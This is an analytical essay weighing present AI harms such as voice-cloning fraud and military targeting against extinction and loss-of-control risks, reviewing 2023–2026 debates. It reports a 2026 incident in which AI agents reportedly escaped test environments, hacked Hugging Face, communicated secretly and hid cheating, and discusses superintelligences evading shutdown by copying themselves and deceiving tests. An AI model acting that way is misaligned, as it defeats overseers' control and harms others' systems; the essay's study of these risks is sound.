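# Comparing Practical AI Harms with Long-Term AI Risks as Threats to Social Order

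## Social order, moral order and the two kinds of AI threat

People worry about artificial intelligence (AI) for at least two reasons. Some point to the damage it already does through fraud, deception, job losses and weapons that work as intended. Others fear that future systems will escape human control and end human society. Both groups say that AI threatens social order, but they have different events in mind.

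In a voice-cloning fraud, a criminal might copy a young woman's voice from a video she posted online and use a program to imitate it in a call to her father. He hears what sounds like his daughter crying after a car crash and asking for money, so he sends it. The loss may ruin him, but it falls on one man, the police can investigate the crime, and his bank can start ringing customers back before it releases large payments.

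If AI systems took over, there would be no police or banks left to repair the harm. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, described a sequence that some safety researchers fear, in which companies use AI to build better AI so fast that safety work falls behind. The new systems would then develop goals of their own, secretly seize resources, and wipe out humanity because it is in the way. Huo made clear that AI has not reached this point. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, told her that people could not recover from a loss of control once AI systems were smart enough and had enough power over data centres, factories and weapons.

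The fraud weakens something people rely on when they decide whom to trust, while the takeover would end people's power to make and enforce rules. Whether it makes sense to call both threats to social order depends on what social order is, a question that long predates AI.

### Order, cooperation and morality

Thomas Hobbes gave the problem its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651). Suppose two people would both gain from a bargain, but one has to deliver first. That person has no assurance that the other will deliver afterwards, unless both fear some power that punishes cheats. Without such a power, holding back is sensible, and since everyone can work this out, hardly anyone farms, trades or builds more than they can personally defend. Hobbes's answer was a sovereign strong enough to make keeping a promise safer than breaking it.

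Both AI threats fit this account. A cloned voice makes it riskier to go first, because the father can no longer take his daughter's voice as proof that he is talking to her. A takeover would threaten the sovereign. Hobbes thought people had reason to submit to a common power partly because they are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. An AI system far more capable than any human would not have that reason to submit, and it is hard to see how any police force could give it another.

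The social theorist Jon Elster pointed out in *The Cement of Society* (1989) that "social order" covers two things, predictable conduct and cooperation. Conduct can be predictable without cooperation, as in a blood feud, where each family knows that the other will retaliate, and roughly against whom. A usable definition needs both elements. Social order is the state in which people can predict one another's conduct well enough to cooperate, and in which something keeps violence and cheating in check.

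Fear of punishment can't fully explain this, since most people keep most promises when nobody is watching. Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, argued in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893) that even a private contract depends on rules that the two parties never agreed between themselves but feel obliged to follow. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that people hold one another responsible through attitudes such as resentment, indignation, gratitude and guilt, and that they suspend those attitudes towards anyone they have come to see as someone to be managed or treated. Moral order, then, is the part of social order that rests on shared norms that people feel bound by and on holding people responsible when they break them. The father can resent the man who robbed him even if the police never find the man. Resenting the speech program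 would make much less sense, and part of the worry about more independent AI systems is that there may be no obvious person to resent.

Social order can survive a great deal of immorality. New York City had more than 2,200 murders in 1990, yet the subway ran, tenants paid rent and strangers did business with each other. An orderly society can also be deeply immoral. In the American South before the Civil War, courts enforced contracts for the sale of human beings and insurers wrote policies on their lives. Conduct was predictable, and free people cooperated on a large scale. Slaveholders also shared norms that they felt bound by, so a moral order in Durkheim's descriptive sense can itself be unjust. The number of wrongs people commit with AI therefore doesn't show that social order is failing, and AI may be causing serious wrongs even in a calm society.

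### Practical harm and existential risk

A practical harm is damage from AI systems that exist or soon will, which falls on identifiable people and leaves society able to recover. The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, listed several: a flood of low-quality machine-made content, the theft of intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres, hidden harm to the people who prepare data, and job displacement. Society's ability to recover is the important part of the definition, but the harm can still be serious, and some victims will not recover.

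An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or a dystopia with no way out. This definition follows the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that in the AI debate the term should primarily mean extinction, because most of the debate is about extinction. They had some reason to want a narrower definition, since they found writers on both sides switching between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying whether these meant different things.

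The narrow usage is less helpful for studying social order, though, because extinction leaves no society to be orderly or disorderly. The broader definition also includes collapse and permanent tyranny, in which people would still live together under terrible conditions. A collapse would destroy both predictability and cooperation. A permanent tyranny might be extremely predictable, with very little crime, but its subjects would have lost any means of holding their rulers responsible.

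Existential risk also differs from loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Swoboda and colleagues separate two routes to extinction. In one, AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human interests and resist correction. The other involves accident and misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen. In the misuse case, the AI might do exactly what its users asked.

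### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People often sort these dangers by time, with practical harms as "near-term" issues and existential risks as "long-term" ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the two labels bundle four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the issue come from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones?
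- **Impacts:** are the effects immediate, or do they reach much further into the future?
- **Certainty:** is the issue well understood, or is it speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it matter whether the effects are especially large in scale?

All four are matters of degree, and they are not fully independent, since someone who cares most about very large effects will probably have to accept more speculation. But they vary separately often enough that grouping them together is misleading. Prunkl and Whittlestone found one author defining "near-term" by when an issue arises and "long-term" by how advanced the AI is, so an advanced system that arrives soon does not clearly belong in either category.

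The voice-cloning fraud is at the near end of every scale because it uses existing technology, does its damage at once, is easy to understand, and is small as a single event. Other practical harms fit less neatly. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* recounts 2024 reporting by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, according to which the Israeli military used an AI tool called Lavender to draw up kill lists in Gaza, and another automated system to track the listed people to their homes, where bombs then killed them and their families. (The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants.) If the reporting is right, this was current technology with immediate effects on a large scale. The case also strains the definition of practical harm a little. Humanity can recover from what happened in Gaza, but the society in Gaza might not, so the case counts as practical only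 if "society" means human society at large.

Current systems may also have lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether injustices perpetuated by today's algorithms could irreversibly affect inequality, and how applications that need large amounts of data are changing privacy norms. They posed these as open questions, and suspected that researchers neglected them because they combine near-term capabilities with long-term impacts.

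An extreme harm need not be distant or require very advanced AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers had a drug-design system generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than known agents. A list of candidate molecules is a long way from a weapon, and further still from extinction, but the step the AI performed did not require superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, expresses doubt that AI is close to acting on its own motives, but still argues that software can do "terrible damage" without being autonomous.

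The expected timing has changed too. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that superhuman AI was too far away to be an existential threat, and two defenders of the concern replied that their case had never depended on it being close. By 2026 the people giving the warnings were talking about the end of the decade, so "long-term" is now a poor name for what they fear, whether or not their forecast is right.

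The two sides still differ most over certainty. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said he didn't worry about dangerous superintelligence for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Olson repeated the comparison eleven years later in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* She would put the immediate risks to cybersecurity, privacy and human agency ahead of extinction, whose probability and path "remain deeply uncertain". Prunkl and Whittlestone think the tension between working on extreme problems and working on well-understood ones may be a central cause of the split. That seems right, so better forecasts alone may not settle the matter, because people also disagree about how much weight an uncertain disaster deserves.

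### The public dispute, 2023 to 2026

Warnings of extinction by AI are older than the current argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Heads of the leading AI companies signed it, along with many academics who had no stake in those companies.

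An editorial in the journal *Nature* responded within weeks, in June 2023, urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI was already causing. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial argued that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to build AI and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation. The claim that such talk distracts from present harms has been the critics' best-known argument since.

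The two positions changed less over three years than the technology did. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents (systems that carry out long tasks without supervision) hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Huo reported that, according to the transcripts, the agents understood that people did not want them to do this and did it anyway.

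On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon's claim was narrower than the headlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it but did not call it fake. He had spent three years at the two companies, only four months of that at Anthropic, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic* reports that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise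 safety to beat a competitor. He feared what the race would do later. He told CBS News, in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, that today's AI is safe for everyday use and poses no imminent threat to humanity. So his testimony is good evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

A colleague's reply probably did as much as the resignation to keep the story in the news. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people want), wrote that Coxon was correct, that the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10 per cent, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a milder official statement, Anthropic described enormous benefits and unprecedented risks and pointed to its safeguards. Senator Bernie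 Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

Coxon and his critics also disagree about the summer's incidents. In NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he called the Hugging Face hack "concrete proof" that AI could spontaneously decide to go rogue. The Breakthrough Journal writers saw little evidence that the agents had acted of their own volition, but still thought the behaviour was a reason for concern.

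Few of the critics claimed that AI was harmless. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted his account of what people in the AI companies think. But it rejected the extinction scenario and said that a decade of such talk had made those companies richer and more powerful. *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (Albergotti, 2026) warned that belief in the extinction scenario obscures real risks such as economic or societal destabilisation. The Nation saw obedient AI as the threat. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators.

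In October, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rebutted that last accusation at length. It pointed out that researchers with no company ties are just as worried, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before either company existed. This is evidence against the idea that the companies invented the fear to sell a product. It doesn't address the separate complaint that the fear, even if sincere, draws attention away from other problems.

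By November the argument had reached state-level public affairs television, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, said that building it with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was on the other side. He thinks the takeover risk is overblown and the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because people will get nearly all their information through AI.

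## The view that AI's harms are practical, not existential

Critics who call AI's harms practical rather than existential may be making any of three claims: that AI could not end humanity, that it might but the chance is too small or too hard to know to act on, or, most modestly, that the danger has not arrived yet. Public argument tends to confuse these claims, although each needs its own evidence. Someone who holds only the third could consistently want strict limits on AI research now.

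### Who claims what

Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator and former investment banker, is one of the few people who defend the claim that AI could not end humanity. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a November 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he put the probability at "literally zero". He reasons that no single system can take control, because many AI systems will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. That is a reason to think a takeover by one system is less likely, but it doesn't reduce the risk to zero, because several competing systems might still do great damage between them. He also gave a 5 per cent chance that people will have swapped every human body for silicon by 2050, which some would count as extinction.

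Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) takes nearly the same position and calls every assumption behind the takeover scenario fatally flawed. But much of its argument is that AI could help against pandemics, asteroid strikes and climate change. Those are good reasons to value AI, but a technology that protects people in one use can still endanger them in another.

Most critics make a weaker claim. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues granted that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility" but called it extremely unlikely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody can estimate the chance well enough to guide policy. These two positions usually appear on the same side of the debate, but they are hard to reconcile because calling the chance very small is itself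 an estimate.

People can doubt numerical estimates of AI risk and still support precautions. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* (2026) is sceptical of Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, arguing that no empirical method could produce it. It still favours precautions, such as ensuring that people can withdraw an AI system's access and stop it.

Both sides agree that the danger has not arrived yet. Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that superintelligent AI posed no "clear and present" existential risk, and even Jacob Coxon says much the same of today's systems. They disagree about how much warning people will get. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about and research. He expects AI's large effects, good and bad, to take decades.

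### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton University, have developed the practical view furthest in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform society on a similar scale while people stay in charge of it. They offer this as the median outcome and don't assign it a probability.

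Narayanan and Kapoor begin by distinguishing capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors but have vastly more power because they have better tools and knowledge. AI adds to those tools. The usual fear is that AI systems will gain more and more power as they become more capable, and that people will lose control of them. Those who hold this fear doubt that anyone can keep a capable enough system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may keep growing indefinitely, but they want to prevent that growth from giving AI systems more power.

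Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, such as by giving it power. They make the same prediction about forecasting events such as elections. They give little weight to laboratory tests of persuasion in which the person loses nothing by being persuaded, or loses only a £20 bonus that goes to charity, since people give to charity anyway. The prediction matters because, as they acknowledge, control is much easier if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded worry. A system might also break into computers, and they rely on defenders having AI tools of their own to counter this.

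Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that institutions adopt new technology slowly. After a method is invented, somebody has to build a product with it and organisations have to change how they work. Their best example is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt new tools slowly. Electric power took about 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

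Some of their evidence on AI itself is old. They cite a finding that in August 2024, before agents could work for hours unsupervised, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The broader economy still fitted their account in May 2026, when the Knight First Amendment Institute published their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* American unemployment was below 5 per cent, growth was about average, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable.

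The May 2026 essay also makes clear that slow adoption does little to prevent misuse. A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital's computers without the kind of reorganisation a factory might need to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that misuse risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, not on the speed of adoption. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI system that escapes its operators, because it wouldn't have to wait for companies to adopt it either. So on loss of control, the argument depends mostly on its remaining steps, which concern supervision and defence.

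On supervision, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of a giant brain in a box. They also reject having a person approve every decision, because the person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less careful competitor. They prefer a set of methods from ordinary engineering:

- audits before and during use, and monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves oddly;
- circuit breakers that stop a system automatically once it crosses a safety threshold;
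- "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what its task requires;
- designs that make actions reversible.

They expect more and more human work to consist of this sort of control. They think firms will mostly want it, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. In self-driving cars, the cautious company Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. But they acknowledge that social media is a counterexample. Companies competed by relying more and more on recommendation algorithms for their feeds, and neither the market nor regulators did much to stop them, partly because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product.

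They leave military AI out of the analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is fair in an already long essay, but it means their optimism about human control doesn't cover targeting systems like the one the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza, or any other AI whose users intend it to kill.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have to deal with AI systems that misbehave on their own. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a strong reply to the fear of an over-literal machine, but it works less well against a deceptive one, which would behave properly in early tests to pass them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering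 problem and expect AI to help detect it, since developers can look inside the system they are testing. They concede that whether they are right depends on how good the tools for looking inside become.

### Resilience or prevention

On policy, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, a society's capacity to take harm, limit the damage and recover. Their examples include protecting the free press, rewarding people who find software flaws and screening orders for dangerous biological materials. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, their name for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Richards and colleagues similarly argue for treating AI manipulation as an extension of phishing and countering it with training and software that would be useful anyway.

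Nonproliferation worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the main techniques are public and freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restrictions would delay the spread of AI by a few months, and governments that wanted a longer delay would have to keep tightening them. Restrictions would also concentrate AI in a few companies, so a single leak or security flaw could defeat them. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the American government once tried to restrict encryption and even opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. It later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

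The two strategies conflict over whether to release models openly. Open release spreads defensive tools and keeps any one company from becoming too powerful, but if a superintelligence is possible, it might also put one beyond anybody's control. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension inescapable and advise promoting openness cautiously while being ready to change course. That is sensible, but their preferred policy then depends on how likely superintelligence is, and they think estimates of that probability are worthless.

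In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. These include the claims that AI will diffuse slowly, that control can be enough without alignment, and that a risk should get low priority if it is speculative. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives no reason to oppose laws on deepfakes, job displacement or other harms from AI already in use. They would probably agree, since they think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophic risks.

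### Extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and research could find out whether it is. They put catastrophic misalignment in this class, along with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course was already fixed, and the 2 per cent reflected the astronomers' uncertainty about it, which further measurements removed. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that haven't happened yet, so more observation today can't settle it.

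They then argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. Car insurers can work from millions of past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game, but there is no such record or reliable model for AI catastrophe. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement and differ by orders of magnitude. Hubinger's is 10 per cent, for example, and Prakash Narayanan's is zero.

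This is a good objection to treating such figures as measurements, but a weaker one to taking the risk seriously. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to that year's *Nature* editorial, appeals to the ordinary risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Astronomers kept watching the asteroid until they knew whether it would hit, rather than dismissing a 2 per cent chance as speculative. With AI, though, the most informative observation might be to build the system and see what it does, which could itself be dangerous.

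In November 2026, Breakthrough Journal published another objection to extinction probabilities. The writers, who have spent their careers arguing with environmentalists about catastrophe, think extinction is the wrong standard. Their example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that tried to rule out various routes to extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because the world doesn't have enough working warheads to kill everyone, although a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions. But RAND thought secret mass production of greenhouse gases could plausibly cause extinction. The Breakthrough writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

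They are right that a disaster on this scale matters whether or not anybody survives it, but that makes "catastrophic, not existential" less comforting than it sounds. A war that killed billions could also cause a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, which would be an existential catastrophe on the broader definition. The Breakthrough argument shows that people talk too much about extinction, but it gives little reason to rule out AI destroying social order.

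They also call misalignment incoherent, because people describe a model as misaligned both when it obeys (by helping to make a bioweapon) and when it disobeys (by hacking a website to get an answer). The criticism is partly fair when applied to vague talk about "human values", but it doesn't apply to the narrower definition that Narayanan and Kapoor use, in which a misaligned system acts against the intent of its developer or user. OpenAI's agents fit that definition when they hacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not intend them to do so.

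Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the September dispute in October 2026, in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They think most people overlooked the possibility that the warnings are sincere but mistaken, and bad for AI safety. Yet they concede more than most critics, agreeing that governments spend far too little on protection against catastrophe. They also say that Dario Amodei's worry about swarms of agents "taking over the entire internet", though somewhat hyperbolic, is not obviously impossible and deserves study. Narayanan was teaching students five years ago that cascading failures could take down nearly the whole internet for a long time. But they reject the further step from such disasters to an AI that ends humanity.

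### The checkpoints argument

Richards and colleagues give a reason to expect that people would stop AI before it threatened humanity. One species drives out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and they argue that AI is in no position to do any of these. People supply its electricity and chips, it has no bodies to hunt with, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build. They say a superintelligence would recognise its dependence and want to preserve humanity, much as people want to preserve the plants that make oxygen.

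That only holds while the dependence lasts, and Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligence in a fully automated economy might decide that people were superfluous. They think such an economy is a long way off, partly because robotics is developing much more slowly than software, and they expect many chances to intervene on the way. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, drawing also on Steven Pinker and Eric Schmidt, as follows:

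1. A superintelligent AI would have to get through several distinct checkpoints before it could threaten humanity.
2. These include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the whole economy and to give it access to weapons of mass destruction. A final checkpoint is people's ability to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

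It follows that people can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well, but they may not do so.

Swoboda and colleagues think that every checkpoint after the building of a superintelligence is unreliable. Such a system could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, and hack into weapons facilities that nobody had let it enter. It could expect an attempt to shut it down and copy itself elsewhere beforehand. The decision to build it is more promising, but that checkpoint works only if people recognise the danger and agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. New models have surprised their own developers, and not one leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for in 2023. (One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for that institute.)

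They reply to the later checkpoints that a superintelligence would presumably outwit its guards. This is nearly true by definition, because they take superintelligence to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Richards and colleagues can answer that AI must first pass through weaker stages, when people can still outwit it. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that AI may never outperform people who use AI. It is therefore more useful to ask whether systems become visibly dangerous while people can still stop them.

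The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 is mixed evidence for this view. The agents were well short of superintelligent, but they used message boards to communicate secretly, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating, so the checkpoint at which people decide what a system may access failed. In 2016 Schmidt had asked whether people wouldn't notice a dangerous AI and turn it off. People did notice this attack, but the victim noticed before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI concluded only on the 20th, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then moved to contain them.

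Breakthrough Journal takes a calmer view of the incident. OpenAI had set its agents impossible tasks with virtually unlimited computing budgets in a poorly secured test environment, and had deliberately turned off the standard safeguards in its commercial products. Earlier training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. The journal sees no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and compares the tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something breaks. This is a fair defence of the products, but the tests still failed to keep the agents out of somebody else's systems. The hack is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, because nobody had deployed these agents.

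Ordinary business use seems to support the checkpoints argument better. *At a glance* lists Narayanan and Kapoor's recent work on agents, including a February 2026 paper on how far reliability lags behind capability and a June essay arguing that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. While agents remain unreliable, companies have a commercial reason to keep people checking the agents' work, which gives them the kind of control the argument needs.

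Companies hand over control in small pieces. A firm that lets an AI agent pay invoices without approval does so to save money, and it has no reason to ask whether it is helping to build an economy that doesn't need people. Thousands of such decisions could add up to a great deal of automation without any of them seeming like a point to stop and reconsider. Richards and colleagues say that each major step would give people a chance to intervene, but they don't say who would be responsible for doing so. RAND (2026) expects that damaging incidents may become persistent as companies and governments build autonomous agents into complex systems. Frequent incidents might serve as warnings, but they might also become so familiar that people stop reacting, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor fear from gradual decay in general.

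Swoboda and colleagues also examine an argument from human frailty, according to which curbing people's recklessness and malice would also deal with the existential risk. The next section discusses the broader view behind this argument.

### The distraction argument

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms doesn't depend on whether extinction is possible. Swoboda and colleagues put the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions and press for self-regulation, leads AI companies to turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to aim their laws at future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

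For each alleged effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present problems. Investment has certainly grown, with funding for generative AI reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this growth than talk of existential risk, since it impressed investors and frightened people at about the same time. More investment could also pay for work on present problems.

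As for executives, Swoboda and colleagues point out that powerful companies have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. Talk of catastrophe strengthens the case for regulation, so it would be an odd strategy for a company trying to avoid it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) makes a subtler complaint, that the industry gains prestige from the idea that only its own geniuses can understand the danger they have made. The linguist Emily Bender says that the media believe insiders of both kinds too readily and label everyone else a sceptic. That could be true even if every warning led to stricter rules, and people who study present harms would still get less of a hearing.

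Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from warning regulators about safety, which suggests it wanted less discussion of any kind of risk.

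Proponents of this view note that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. This evidence is now dated, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and Newsom signed a narrower law on the most advanced models that September. California's record shows that one legislature can work on both kinds of problem.

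The second premise depends on attention being a fixed quantity, and Swoboda and colleagues deny that it is always fixed. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

Richards and colleagues have a better argument than the one Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, because it doesn't depend on the four effects. They point out that rules written with a superintelligence in mind can make other problems worse. Limits on releasing models openly might help stop an AI from spreading out of control, but they also make AI companies harder to scrutinise and monopolies harder to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about nonproliferation. Such policies would conflict even if voters and politicians had unlimited attention.

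### The Zurich experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about different risks.

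Reading about AI catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which had concerned them more than existential risks to begin with. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as humanlike, concludes that this weighs against a simple distraction effect on individuals. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the contrary view that influential governance agendas can cause well-documented harms to be overlooked.

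How much weight a finding of no reduction deserves depends on how small a reduction the study could detect. The 10,800 participants were split among three experiments with several groups in each, so a typical comparison might involve about 1,000 people on each side. The standard error of the difference would then be about 0.045 standard deviations. Such a comparison would usually detect a fall in concern of an eighth of a standard deviation but could easily miss one of a twentieth. A large distraction effect from a few headlines is therefore unlikely, but the experiments can't exclude a small one that builds up over months of coverage.

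A more basic limit is that the experiments measure people's concerns, while the distraction argument is mostly about what institutions do with limited time and money. A survey participant can give both kinds of risk the highest score, but a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee has limited time to meet.

Swoboda and colleagues report that Erich Grunewald examined some institutional indicators in December 2023. He found that search interest in AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady while talk of existential risk rose, and that AI ethics organisations were still getting funding. His figures come from the first year of the dispute, long before Coxon's resignation, and can't show what would have happened if talk of existential risk had not risen. ChatGPT increased interest in all AI topics, so present harms could have gained attention while their share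 of it fell.

### Voters, lawmakers and funders

Voters give AI very little attention. AI as Normal Technology reported in October 2026 that about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing computer technology as the most important problem in Gallup polls. Many more express concern when pollsters ask about AI directly. The Zurich experiments measured this prompted concern, not which worry would come to mind in a voting booth. Most people would probably think of neither while voting.

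Narayanan and Kapoor think the media favour stories about extinction. They say the summer's agent hacks got a few headlines and Coxon's resignation got orders of magnitude more. But journalists had largely passed over the hacks before Coxon posted anything, so his warnings can't have displaced coverage of them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give a more ordinary explanation for the sparse coverage. They point out that hacks are in the news every day and that these did no known harm to ordinary people. Coxon cited the hacks as evidence, so he may even have alerted people who had missed them.

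Lawmakers have time for only a limited number of issues, so competition between issues should be easier to see among them than among voters. The available figures are suggestive at best. American state legislators introduced about 700 bills on AI in 2024 and passed dozens of them, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, when warnings of extinction were already common. In Britain, *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reported that the campaign group ControlAI had, by its own count, briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 had supported its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. This shows that a small group can get existential risk onto politicians' agendas quickly, and by 2026, with Bernie Sanders's promised bill, the subject had also reached the US Senate. It doesn't show that anyone dropped a bill on fraud or deepfakes to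 make room. Testing that would require sorting several years of bills by the harm they address and checking whether the mix changed.

Both camps want transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but Narayanan and Kapoor could find no concrete US federal action on any of them by May 2026. If one camp had been crowding out the other, the measures both support should have made the most progress. Narayanan and Kapoor instead blame a government with too many veto points and too much procedure, and they think this is also why dramatic executive action looks so tempting.

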